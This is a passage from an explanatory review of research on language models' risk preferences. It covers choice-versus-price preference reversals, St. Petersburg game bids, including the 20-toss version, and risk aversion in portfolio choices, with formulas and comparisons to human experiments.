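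Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972; published in a journal in 1973). The 44 players, including seven professional dealers, bet their own money. When the bets were favorable, players who had chosen the bet more likely to win still put a higher price on the high-prize bet 81% of the time. Those who had chosen the high-prize bet put a higher price on the other bet only 10% of the time.

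The casino game also included unfavorable bets, which help rule out the simpler explanation that players set high prices just because they wanted to keep their bets and play them. Players had to pay the dealer to get rid of an unfavorable bet, so that motive would have worked against the predicted reversals. Yet when players chose the bet with the larger possible loss, they later priced it as the worse of the two 76% of the time. One would expect this if they started from the amount they could lose and adjusted too little.

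Later researchers have made reversals rarer but have not eliminated them. As Collins and James (2015) recount, Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996 by replacing the pricing task with markets of several people. Valuations from price lists can also disagree with direct choices. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants usually chose the low-risk lottery but on average gave the high-risk one a higher certainty equivalent.

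### Four models, asked 25,920 times

The May 2026 experiment adapted this design to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its sole author preregistered the plan, posted the results online and describes the paper as a work in progress.

The models saw 28 pairs of gambles in which one offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize, and eight in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the model was asked in separate calls, with no memory between them, which gamble it preferred, what it would sell the likelier bet for, and what it would sell the high-prize bet for. Each model answered every question 10 times at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, in three formats. The main format gave probabilities as decimals, another gave them as fractions, and the third described the choice in terms of ownership, which brings it closer to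 the selling question.

The study's measure starts from two numbers. Let c be the share of answers that choose the likelier bet, and v the probability that the model prices it above the high-prize bet, with ties split evenly. If one draws a choice and a pair of prices independently, the probability that they disagree is

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers the human pattern of choosing the likelier bet and pricing the other higher. The second covers the opposite pattern.

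Suppose a model chooses the likelier bet in 8 of 10 answers, so c = 0.8. It prices the likelier bet higher in 30% of comparisons, the high-prize bet higher in 60%, and the two equally in the remaining 10%. Counting each tie as half gives v = 0.35. Inconsistency is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

Some of that inconsistency might be noise. A model with c = v = 0.8 shows no overall difference between choosing and pricing, but its inconsistency is still 0.32 because both kinds of answer vary from call to call. The study therefore also reports a lower bound, |c − v|, which is 0.45 in the example. However the answers are paired, at most 35% of pairs can favor the likelier bet in both tasks and at most 20% can favor the high-prize bet in both, so at least 45% must conflict.

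In the main format, averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Measure | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Human pattern | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Opposite pattern | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Inconsistency was low on the eight pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare and price gambles when there was no trade-off. Refusals and formatting don't explain the result either, since there were no full refusals, only nine answers were unreadable, and each gamble came first equally often.

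All four models were more consistent at the higher reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Most of the improvement came from answers varying less. The part of inconsistency above the lower bound fell by 10.6 points, from 14.2 to 3.6, while the lower bound fell by 7.1. More reasoning thus made the models' answers much more repeatable, but did less to bring their prices into line with their choices.

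### Comparing the models with people

Lichtenstein and Slovic's published counts allow a rough comparison between people and models. The rate of the human pattern minus the rate of the opposite pattern equals c − v, where c is how often a group chose the likelier bet and v is how often it priced that bet higher. This difference doesn't depend on how the answers are paired, so the groups can be compared even though each person answered both kinds of question and each model call answered only one.

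| Experiment | Human pattern | Opposite pattern | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 39.4 |
| Students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 14.4 |
| Students, selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 27.3 |
| Casino players, favorable bets | 38.2% | 5.2% | 33.1 |
| Models, lowest reasoning setting | 38.9% | 9.5% | 29.4 |
| Models, highest reasoning setting | 25.4% | 5.3% | 20.1 |

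At the lowest setting, the models' gap is within the range for the groups of people who named selling prices. At the highest setting, it is smaller than in any of those groups but larger than among the students who named buying prices. The studies used different bets, so the exact order means little.

It is unclear whether asking for buying prices would shrink the gap in models as it does in people. Unlike people, the models that Tak and colleagues tested with mugs and notebooks offered more to buy an item than they asked for when selling it. If they did the same with gambles, asking for buying prices might make overpricing worse.

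### How much could noise explain?

The lower bound can be too high because the study estimated c and v from few answers. A model that answered at random in both tasks would have no true gap, but with 10 answers of each kind, its observed |c − v| would average roughly 17 points. But chance gaps go in both directions, so they should mostly cancel in the average of c − v. That average was 20 to 29 points, so there is a real difference between the two tasks.

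A real difference between c and v still doesn't prove that the models lack stable preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that a chooser with one fixed value for each gamble can have different values of c and v if choosing and pricing are not equally noisy. Suppose a model reliably picks the likelier bet, with c = 0.95, but its prices vary so much that v is only 0.60. Both numbers indicate the same preference, though the prices do so less clearly, yet the lower bound would be 35 points.

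If the noise is symmetric, their model requires c and v to fall on the same side of one half. The worked example, with c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, fails that condition. An average gap of 20 or 29 points can still meet it, since two numbers on the same side of one half can differ by as much as 50 points.

O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that experiments on people almost never include enough repetitions to run this test on one individual. Repeating the questions is easy with a language model, and one would then count how many of the 28 pairs have c and v on opposite sides of one half. Ten answers per question are too few to judge any single pair, but a hundred would usually be enough.

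The same paper makes the human pattern look less settled. It reanalyzed 323 earlier experiments and found that, even under its strictest assumptions, only 20% were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. In newer data where the same people made choices and gave valuations, it rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments, but choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half. For pairs of risky lotteries, the kind used with the four models, it found no systematic direction. However, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that reasonable error rates could not produce their results, and it is hard to attribute 127 students reversing every time to carelessness.

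### Ties can look like reversals

A risk-neutral model could also score badly on the May 2026 measure. If it prices both gambles at their EV of $8, the prices tie and v is 0.5, so the inconsistency formula gives 0.5 whatever the model chooses. If the model always breaks ties in favor of the likelier bet, c is 1, the lower bound is also 0.5, and all of the inconsistency counts as the human pattern.

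This is a realistic possibility, because in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, every model except GPT-4o-mini took fewer than half of the tied gambles, and OpenAI's models always chose the certain option in Payne's tied problems. Those choices involved a sure amount, but the same tendency could lead models to choose an 80% chance over a 20% chance. The May 2026 study also treats prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, so gambles with slightly different EVs can cause the same problem.

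Ties are unlikely to account for the whole result. They would produce 30.7% inconsistency on their own only if about 17 of the 28 pairs were ties, and the set also included pairs in which one bet had a modestly higher EV. A risk-neutral model should be perfectly consistent on those pairs as long as the difference exceeds 25 cents. Reporting the results separately by the size of the EV difference would show how much inconsistency remains without the ties.

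### Why would a model's prices and choices differ?

The paper's leading suggestion is Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation, that asking for a price draws attention to dollar amounts, while asking for a choice draws more attention to the probability of winning. A model that calculates EV should be less susceptible to this effect, because EV is a better starting point for a price than the prize is. That fits the improvement at higher reasoning settings. The test that worked with students would also work here. Raising the prize and lowering its probability, with EV held constant, should raise the model's price for the high-prize bet but leave its choices mostly unchanged.

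Longer answers might also contribute, since the models wrote about 452 tokens on average at the highest setting and 47 at the lowest. Answer length can't be the full explanation, because Gemini also became more consistent even though its visible answers got slightly shorter. Its hidden reasoning may have grown longer, and providers may change several things at once when a user selects a higher setting.

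A model might also switch between methods, calculating EV in some calls and using a rule of thumb such as "take the better odds" in others. Each method could be coherent, and the inconsistency could arise because different questions trigger the methods at different rates. If so, the prices for a gamble should form clusters, one of them at the EV. Prices that were all moderately too high would fit the attention account better.

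Recall is harder to exclude, because preference reversals have been a standard topic in psychology and economics for 50 years, and a model could have learned that people choose the likelier bet and overprice the other. Unusual amounts such as $10.04, the smallest top prize in the study, don't rule this out. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a method that could help. It tells models that people prefer one of two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. It then checks whether the models give up value to get the favored currency. A version for reversals could falsely tell models that people usually overprice the likelier bet. A model that then began to overprice that bet would be copying the description.

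Whichever explanation is right, we can't tell from a reversal alone whether the choice or the price departs from EV. The simplest check is to compare each price with the gamble's EV, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their students. In Mikaelson and colleagues' price lists, several models valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at almost exactly its EV, but high-prize bets have a lower chance of winning, and those are the bets the students mispriced.

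### Prices without gambles

Evidence from choices and prices that don't involve odds gives some reason to doubt the models' prices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in areas such as animals, countries and policy, and fitted one utility ranking to each model's answers in each area. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and area, so a model's choices can be highly consistent with one another.

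Prices were less coherent in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, where Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveler's or tenant's tastes. In one question, they asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In another, they gave two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make them equally attractive. If someone would pay up to $300 for flight A and $250 for flight B, and both cost $200, then B has to become $50 cheaper to be as attractive as A.

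The models' answers often broke this rule. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. Most disagreements were about the size of the difference. The methods clearly favored opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most of these reversals (six), and GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest (one each).

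The reversal rates aren't directly comparable with those for gambles, because Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when both estimates differed significantly from zero. They also asked about another person's preferences and did not test simple choices. But their questions contained no probabilities, so attitudes to risk can't explain the disagreement. Some of the inconsistency between choosing and pricing gambles may likewise come from the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on anything. If so, a model's stated price for a gamble is a poor measure of how much risk it is willing to take.

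## The St. Petersburg game, where expected value is infinite

The price of an ordinary gamble can be compared with its EV, but this comparison doesn't work for the St. Petersburg game because its EV is infinite. In a recent experiment, most models offered a modest fee to play, which looks like human caution. But when the researchers changed the game to make its EV finite, nearly all the models bid exactly that amount.

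### The game and Bernoulli's answer

The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads first comes on toss n, the prize is $2^n, so it is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 for tails and then heads, $8 after two tails, and so on. The chance that heads first comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible ending adds exactly $1 to the EV:

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

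A risk-neutral chooser should therefore pay any entry fee, although three games in four pay $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713 and treats it as an apparent counterexample to the principle of maximizing EV.

The best-known solution came from his cousin Daniel in 1738. Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, proposed that the worth of money grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. To someone who owns nothing else, a prize of $2^n is then worth n × ln 2, and the expected utility of the game is

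ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

A sure $4 has the same utility as the game, so the game is worth $4. (Bernoulli's prizes were half as large, starting at one ducat, and his answer was two ducats.) The game's value rises slowly with the player's wealth. In Bernoulli's version, it was worth about three ducats to someone with ten and about six to someone with a thousand.

### A maximum fee from 28 models

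In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) described the game to 28 models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and asked each for the most it would pay per play. Each model answered 10 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at temperature 0.7, and the researchers took the median as its bid.

Of the 28 models, 26 gave a finite bid at temperature 0.7, and the median was $10. Finite bids came from 25 models at temperature 0, and the median was $20.

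Huang and colleagues consider such bids similar to those of people, but people seem to bid less. *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Hayden and Platt, 2009) reports a median bid of $1.50 among 220 people for a version with a first prize of $1. Twenty students playing for real money bid a median of $1.75. People's bids rose in proportion to the first prize, so the equivalent bid in the models' game is about $3. The models' median bids were at least three times that.

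The medians are closer to the figures writers on the paradox tend to quote. Nicolaus Bernoulli thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats, and *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* gives $10 as the most people will usually pay. If the models were copying anyone, they may have been copying these writers rather than the people in experiments.

The wording of the question is another possible source. It asked for "only a specific number in dollars" and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples, so a model might have copied the 10 or 20. It also discouraged the answer "infinity", although the researchers accepted that answer when a model gave it. But another prompt in the same study had no examples, and the medians were again $10 and $20, this time with $20 at temperature 0.7. So the examples are probably not the main cause, and the difference between the two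 medians probably has little to do with temperature.

### Cutting the game to 20 tosses

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses. A first heads on toss n still pays $2^n, and each of the 20 tosses adds $1 to the EV. A run of 20 tails pays $2^20, or $1,048,576, with probability 1/2^20, which adds another $1 and brings the EV to $21.

Nearly all the models bid this amount. Huang and colleagues classified 25 of the 28 as bidding at the mathematical limit at temperature 0, and 26 at temperature 0.7, though this label also covers infinite or infeasible bids. The extra dollar suggests that the models accounted for the rule about 20 tails, since a model that had only memorized "one dollar per toss" would have bid $20.

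Yet the full game always pays at least as much as the cut one. The two pay the same unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, in which case the cut game pays $2^20 and the full game pays at least twice that. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore bid at least as much for the full game, whatever their attitude to risk. A model that bids $20 for the full game and $21 for the cut one fails to do this.

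Huang and colleagues report medians and counts instead of each model's bids, but together these show that some models did this. The medians alone wouldn't prove it, because different models could be responsible for the two figures. At temperature 0.7, the median of the 26 finite bids for the full game was $10, so at least 13 models bid $10 or less. All but two models were at the limit in the cut game. At least 11 models therefore bid $10 or less for the full game and $21 or more for the cut one, even though the cut game is worse. By the same reasoning, at least 10 models at temperature 0 bid $20 or less for the full game and $21 or more for the cut one.

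The power utility function x^r shows how far these bids are from any consistent attitude to risk. For r below 1, the full game has a finite certainty equivalent:

(q / (1 − q))^(1/r), where q = 2^(r − 1)

| Worth of money | Value of the full game | Value of the cut game |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, no other wealth | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| r = 0.5 | $5.83 | $5.82 |
| r = 0.8 | $10.83 | $10.11 |
| r = 0.9 | $18.67 | $13.92 |
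| r = 1 (risk-neutral) | infinite | $21.00 |

A chooser who values the full game at $20 has an r of about 0.91 and should pay about $14 for the cut game. A bid of $21 for the cut game, rounded to the nearest dollar, requires an r between about 0.995 and 1.005. That is surprisingly close to risk neutrality, given that someone who pays $21 loses money in 15 games out of 16. The few models that answered "infinity" for the full game would be consistent EV maximizers if they also bid $21 for the cut one.

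A model that answered $21 may have taken the question about its maximum payment as a request for the break-even price, and calculated that price without expressing any willingness to pay it. A risk-neutral bidder stating its true maximum would also answer $21, so the number alone can't distinguish the two.

Huang and colleagues excluded 18 open models, including both versions of Llama 3 70B, because they failed to calculate the EV of the original game correctly. The near-unanimous $21 therefore comes only from models that had already passed a related test.

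By contrast, the limit made no significant difference to what people bid in Hayden and Platt's experiment. They capped the game at 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 flips, which gave expected values from $2.50 to $8.50, and the median bid was $1.50 or $2 each time. They suggest that people value the game by its median payoff, which is the same in all these versions, and give little attention to the rare large prizes.

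This is a problem for the "human-like" label in the model study. Huang and colleagues apply it to a response to the cut game only if the bid falls, which happened for one model at temperature 0 and none at 0.7. Hayden and Platt's typical participant, who bid about the same for both versions of the game, would not qualify. Neither would someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility who rounds to the nearest cent. Still, no sensible rule would count a jump from $10 to $21 as human-like, so the broader contrast between the models and people still holds.

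### Repeated play, stated wealth and occupation

Three other variations kept the prizes unlimited. In one, the model was told it had $10,000 and could play 100 times, paying the same fee each time. In another, it was told it had either $100 or $10,000 in total. In the third, it was given an occupation in Washington with a low, middle or high income.

The table shows how many of the 28 models bid at the limit in each case. The last two columns come from a prompt with an instruction to calculate the game's expected value before stating a maximum payment.

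| Version of the game | Limit | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | EV first, temperature 0 | EV first, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to 20 tosses | $21 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 | $100 per play | 15 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Stated wealth | all of it | 13 | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| Occupation | infinite or extreme bids | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Because the game's expected value is infinite, a risk-neutral chooser should be willing to pay all the money it has, whether that is $100 or $10,000. When the prompt stated their wealth, thirteen models answered roughly this way. At least ten of them had given a finite fee when the prompt didn't state their wealth, so those earlier bids were poor evidence of caution. The models may have bid a finite fee because they had no specific amount to give for "everything I have".

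Someone with logarithmic utility would pay up to about $7.80 to play if their total wealth were $100, and about $14.20 if it were $10,000. If they paid all $10,000, they would have only the prize left, and the game is worth $4 to someone with no other wealth. Bernoulli wrote that a man who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he might gain.

Of the other 15 models, five bid more when they had more wealth but did not bid all of it, which Huang and colleagues count as human-like. The remaining ten responded to wealth weakly, inconsistently or not at all. A model that bids the same amount regardless of wealth may still understand the game. Under logarithmic utility, having a hundred times more money raises the fee a player would pay by only about $6.40, and a player who values the game by its median payoff would not raise it at all.

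The same applies to the occupations, where bids counted as human-like if they rose from a sorter of farm products to a nurse to a computer systems manager. Only four models' bids did so at temperature 0, and six at temperature 0.7. The average salaries for these jobs were $37,007, $118,886 and $235,283. People with logarithmic utility whose entire wealth was a year's pay would pay up to about $16, $18 and $19 to play. A bidder who rounds to the nearest $10 would offer $20 in all three roles and fail the test.

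Repeated play had a bigger effect on the models, even though it doesn't change the EV of each play. About half of them bid $100 per play, the most they could afford for all 100 plays. At that price, the player would lose money overall more than 97% of the time, because winning back the $10,000 almost always requires at least one prize of $8,192 or more. An EV maximizer would accept this, since the rare large prizes more than make up for the losses.

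Hayden and Platt found that people also bid more when they can play repeatedly. Huang and colleagues therefore count a model's bid for repeated play as human-like if it exceeds the model's single-play bid but stays below $100. However, they take the single-play bid from the version with $100 in total wealth, while the repeated version gives the model $10,000. A model that bids more only because it has more money would therefore appear to be responding to repetition. The single-play bid with $10,000 would have been a better comparison.

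### Calculating the expected value first

If finite bids came from failing to notice that the EV is infinite, asking for the calculation first should have removed most of them. It hardly did. At each temperature, 23 models still gave a finite bid for the full game and only five gave an infinite one. (The appendix describes this prompt at one point as presenting the EV to the model, but the printed version asks the model to work it out.)

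The calculation had much more effect when the prompt also stated the model's wealth. The number of models bidding $100 per play for the repeated game rose from 15 to 22 at temperature 0 and from 13 to 22 at temperature 0.7, and five or six more models staked everything in the wealth version. This may be because no one can pay an infinite fee, so the calculation leads to a specific bid only when the prompt states a budget.

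Expected value also doesn't determine the choice when two options have the same expected value, and in those cases the models mostly chose the safer one. In the full St. Petersburg game, they answer with a small round number.

### Asking the model to imagine being human

Huang and colleagues also added "Imagine you are a human" to the question. Across the four altered games at temperature 0, this reduced responses at the mathematical limit from 53 to 40 out of 112 and raised those counted as human-like from 13 to 27. Most of the improvement came in the versions with repeated play or stated wealth, where some models stopped staking as much as they could.

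In the original game, instructing the models to act like people did not generally make them more cautious. At both temperatures, the instruction lowered four models' bids, raised seven and left 17 unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models associate people with low bids and so bid lower when asked to act like them. However, the models may already have been imitating human answers without the instruction, in which case it would have had little effect.

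In the cut game with the ordinary prompt, the instruction lowered only two models' bids at temperature 0 and four models' bids at temperature 0.7. When the models had to calculate the expected value first, the instruction lowered the bids of 16 models at temperature 0 and 20 at temperature 0.7.

The format may explain the difference. The EV-first prompt has separate lines for the expected value and the maximum payment, so a model can write $21 on the first and a smaller amount on the second. The ordinary prompt has room for only one number, and a model that has worked out $21 may report that. Separate lines alone were not enough, since 25 of the 28 models were still at the limit without the human instruction. But with both changes, many models moved below the EV, so they can evidently distinguish a game's value from a person's willingness to pay for it.

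### Base and instruction-tuned models

Huang and colleagues compared three pairs of open Qwen models to see whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes bids more human. Each pair answered with and without the human instruction, giving six comparisons for the original game at each temperature. The tuned model bid less than the untuned one in four of the six at temperature 0 and in three at temperature 0.7, and never bid more.

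Across all versions of the game at temperature 0, tuning lowered 25 of 48 bids and raised 5. It also reduced the number of responses at the limit from 17 to 8 out of 42, but the number counted as human-like rose only from 2 to 5. At temperature 0.7, the number counted as human-like fell from 3 to 1.

These results suggest that tuning may contribute to the low bids. If the low bids came only from human writing in the pretraining data, the base models should bid as little as the tuned ones. But three pairs from one family are weak evidence, and the third pair may not be a proper comparison. Its "base" model is listed as Qwen3-30B-A3B, without the "Base" label the other two have, and Alibaba uses that name for a model it had already tuned.

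### Is the caution only imitation?

Huang and colleagues conclude that models can produce human-like decisions without human-like mechanisms. The cut game supports the claim that the mechanisms aren't human-like, because most of the models bid the expected value there and people don't. It is much weaker evidence that the models' finite bids in the original game imitate human answers.

The experiment recorded the models' bids but not their reasons for them. The researchers turned thinking off for most models but ran some, such as o3 and Grok 4, at a medium reasoning setting. They acknowledge that they didn't give people the same prompts and that their results don't identify the source of the models' behavior. A bid of $20 could therefore come from a remembered human answer, a general habit of naming small sums, or a sensible calculation.

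One such calculation caps the prizes, because nobody could pay the largest ones. If the house can pay at most $2^m, the EV falls to m + 1 dollars. The cut game is identical to the full game played against a house with $1,048,576. Against a house with about a billion dollars, the EV is only $31.

A model that bids $20 may therefore be maximizing EV while assuming that the house can pay at most about half a million dollars. Hayden and Platt cite a calculation by the economist Colin Camerer that adds loss aversion. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should pay at most $17.55 to play if the house can pay a billion dollars, and $22.71 if it can pay a trillion. Doubt about whether the house can pay is a less convincing explanation for a bid of $10, since a risk-neutral bidder would have to believe that the house could pay no more than $512.

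Philosophers disagree about whether such doubts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Jeffrey's objection that anyone who offers the game "is a liar", because no bank is large enough to cover every possible prize. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that even a tiny chance that the promise is genuine makes the EV infinite again. So a strict EV maximizer gets a finite EV only if it is certain that the house's funds are limited. But a model can reasonably ignore a far-fetched possibility when it names a fee.

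But doubts about how much money the house has can't explain the higher bids for the cut game. If the house has less than $1,048,576, the two games are worth the same, and if it has more, the full game is worth more. The doubt would have to be about the house's honesty. A bidder might think that someone who promises unlimited prizes is unlikely to pay even the small ones, and find an offer with a stated maximum more believable. A bidder who thought the unlimited offer had about a 50% chance of being honest, and that an honest house could pay about a million dollars, could reasonably bid $10 for the full game and $21 for the cut game.

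A prompt that guaranteed payment of every prize would test this explanation. Offering both games side by side at the same price would show whether models still choose the worse one. Changing the first prize from $2 to 2 cents would test for imitation, because a model that had based a $10 bid on the prizes should now bid about 10 cents, while one repeating a familiar answer might still bid $10.

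## Investment choices and models' descriptions of their own attitude to risk

To follow expected value in a lottery, a model first has to calculate it. An investment question can give the expected return directly, so a risk-neutral model only needs to pick the larger number. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models such questions, and all twelve gave up some expected return to avoid risk. The amount varied with the model and sometimes with the layout of the question. Other researchers have asked models to name their own attitude to risk, or have changed it by training.

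### Two numbers for each asset

The prompt contains two options for "your annual financial portfolio" and a request for only the letter of the preferred one. In the paper's example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely the returns spread around their average, and its square is the variance. A risk-neutral chooser considers only the expected return, so it takes B.

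A common way to allow for risk is to score each asset as its return minus k/2 times its variance, where a larger k means more caution. The two assets tie when

0.05 − (k/2) × 0.10² = 0.12 − (k/2) × 0.20²

which gives k = 0.07 × 2 / 0.03, or about 4.67. Anyone with a lower k takes B, so choosing B is compatible with neutrality and with a good deal of caution, just as accepting the $5 gamble over a sure $3.50 was.

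Buchanan and Foster use a similar score:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The bracket equals the average squared return, so V is the expected utility of an investor who values a return of x at x − βx². The investor is risk-neutral if β = 0 and risk-averse if β is positive. (In the earlier logistic choice rules, β stood for decisiveness.) In the example, the brackets are 125 and 544, so the assets have equal V at β = 7/419, or about 0.0167.

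### Reading utilities from a model's scores

Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of one), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature 1, the score for "A" minus the score for "B" is the logarithm of the odds of answering A. A difference of 1.4, for example, means that A is about four times as likely as B. Buchanan and Foster interpret this difference as a difference in utility:

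score(A) − score(B) = κ(V_A − V_B)

The scale factor κ measures how decisively the model responds to a given difference in utility.

The study recorded seven open models' scores for 680 pairs of assets, each in both orders. If a model gives the first option a fixed bonus, swapping the order reverses the sign of the difference in utility but not of the bonus, so taking half the difference between the two scores removes the bonus. A regression then estimates how much the corrected score changes with the return and with the average squared return. The first coefficient is κ and the second is −κβ, so β is the negative of the second divided by the first.

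The five commercial models don't provide enough of their scores for this method. Buchanan and Foster instead showed them 400 pairs in both orders, usually 20 times each, and estimated the same two numbers from how often each model chose A.

The link between scores and probabilities is exact, because it is how the models generate text. It would also hold for a model that ignored the assets and answered at random, so it doesn't show that the scores behave like utilities. The evidence that they do is fairly good, because the formula accounts for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' corrected scores. It fits the commercial models' choices less closely, especially those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

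### Every model was risk-averse

The estimates of β were all positive, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. All are below 0.0167, so every fitted model prefers the 12% asset in the example, as a risk-neutral chooser would. Their caution would change the choice if the 12% asset had a high enough standard deviation. Ministral would switch to the 5% asset at about 24%, and Qwen 3 8B at about 48%, whereas a risk-neutral chooser would never switch.

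Bernoulli's logarithmic utility is a useful benchmark here. For someone with all their wealth in the portfolio, it corresponds to a β of roughly 0.005, at least when returns are moderate. Eight of the twelve models had a β of about that size or less.

The benchmark also shows how a single utility function could make a model cautious with portfolios but nearly risk-neutral in small lotteries. Someone with logarithmic utility and $10,000 would value a 50% chance of $20 at about $9.995, but would be visibly cautious about investing the whole $10,000. This is unlikely to fully explain the results for older conversational models, though, since GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at only 7.57 tokens in Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment.

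Taken literally, the formula would mean that Ministral preferred a 44% gain to a 60% gain, because with its β, utility peaks at a return of 44% and then falls. The estimate of β is better understood as a summary of the model's choices among the assets tested, whose expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

A model's attitude to risk is also separate from its decisiveness. The fitted values imply that Google's Gemma 4 31B would choose the 12% asset more than 99.9% of the time, but Ministral only about 55% of the time. Someone who looked only at Ministral's answers to this question might conclude that it was indifferent.

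### Position and an irrelevant third asset

When one asset had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, every model favored it. This shows that the models used the numbers sensibly, but not how cautious they were, because a risk-neutral chooser would pick the same asset.

The models did much worse when the two assets were identical. A chooser with no preference for position would give each letter half the probability, but several models put nearly all of it on one letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this economically harmless, because the chooser gets the same asset either way.

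Their own appendix suggests that it isn't always harmless. They counted how often the seven open models chose the same position after the assets had swapped places:

| Type of pair | Position decided the answer |
|---|---|
| One asset better on both numbers | 0% |
| Higher return with higher risk | 14% |
| Roughly equal utility | 42% |

The 14% of pairs matter because an investor's attitude to risk determines the choice in them. The original example may be one of these pairs for some models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted difference in utility adds about 0.12 to the score for the 12% asset, while being listed first adds about 0.17 on average. The model's most probable answer would then be whichever asset was listed first. The same is true of Ministral, for which utility adds 0.22 and position adds 0.38.

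Buchanan and Foster also added a third asset that was worse than both of the others. It should not change the odds between the first two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries). They score it from 0 to 1 as

2 / (1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 0.92, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 did worst, at 0.12, or a factor of about 15.

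This comparison is biased against decisive models. Gemma's κ is almost 40 times Llama's, so the same small change in utility produces a much larger change in its odds. Even if the odds fall from 2,000 to 1 to 130 to 1, the model still gives the same answer almost every time. The third asset clearly affected the strength of the models' preferences, but the score doesn't measure how often it changed their choices.

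### Is the caution a product of the question?

The experiment's ban on written reasoning, its use of standard deviations, and its investment setting could have made the models look more cautious than they would elsewhere.

The ban on reasoning is the easiest to assess because Buchanan and Foster lifted it for four models. The table gives the bonus for being listed first in approximate percentage points of return, calculated by dividing the position effect by κ.

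| Model | β, letter only | β, reasoning first | First-position bonus, letter only | First-position bonus, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

With reasoning, all four models remained risk-averse, though two became less cautious and two became more cautious. The order in which investments were listed also affected every model's choices more than it did without reasoning. Listing an investment first affected Llama's choices as much as adding 14 percentage points to its annual return.

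With lotteries, by contrast, written reasoning brought Qwen3-4B's choices close to EV. Reasoning may help mainly with the arithmetic, which would explain the difference, since the investment question already gives the expected return. The results for GPT-4o-mini fit this explanation. It took more than half of the gambles with the lower EV in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, but ranked these assets without any cycles.

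The standard deviation is a more likely source of caution. Each option contains two numbers, and risk neutrality requires ignoring one of them. Including the standard deviation in the question may suggest that it should affect the answer, and much of the investment writing in a model's training data treats it as something to avoid. One could test this by describing the same assets by their outcomes. An even chance of losing 5% or gaining 15% has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and an even chance of losing 8% or gaining 32% matches the other asset. If the models' choices moved closer to EV with these descriptions, stating the standard deviation would be responsible for some of their caution.

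All the prompts asked about an annual financial portfolio, so the effect of the investment setting is unknown. It may have affected the choices, because "annual financial portfolio" suggests someone's savings, and a person who reinvests every year has good reason to avoid large losses. GPT-5-nano took some tied gambles in a plain setting but declined every one when the gamble was buying a stock.

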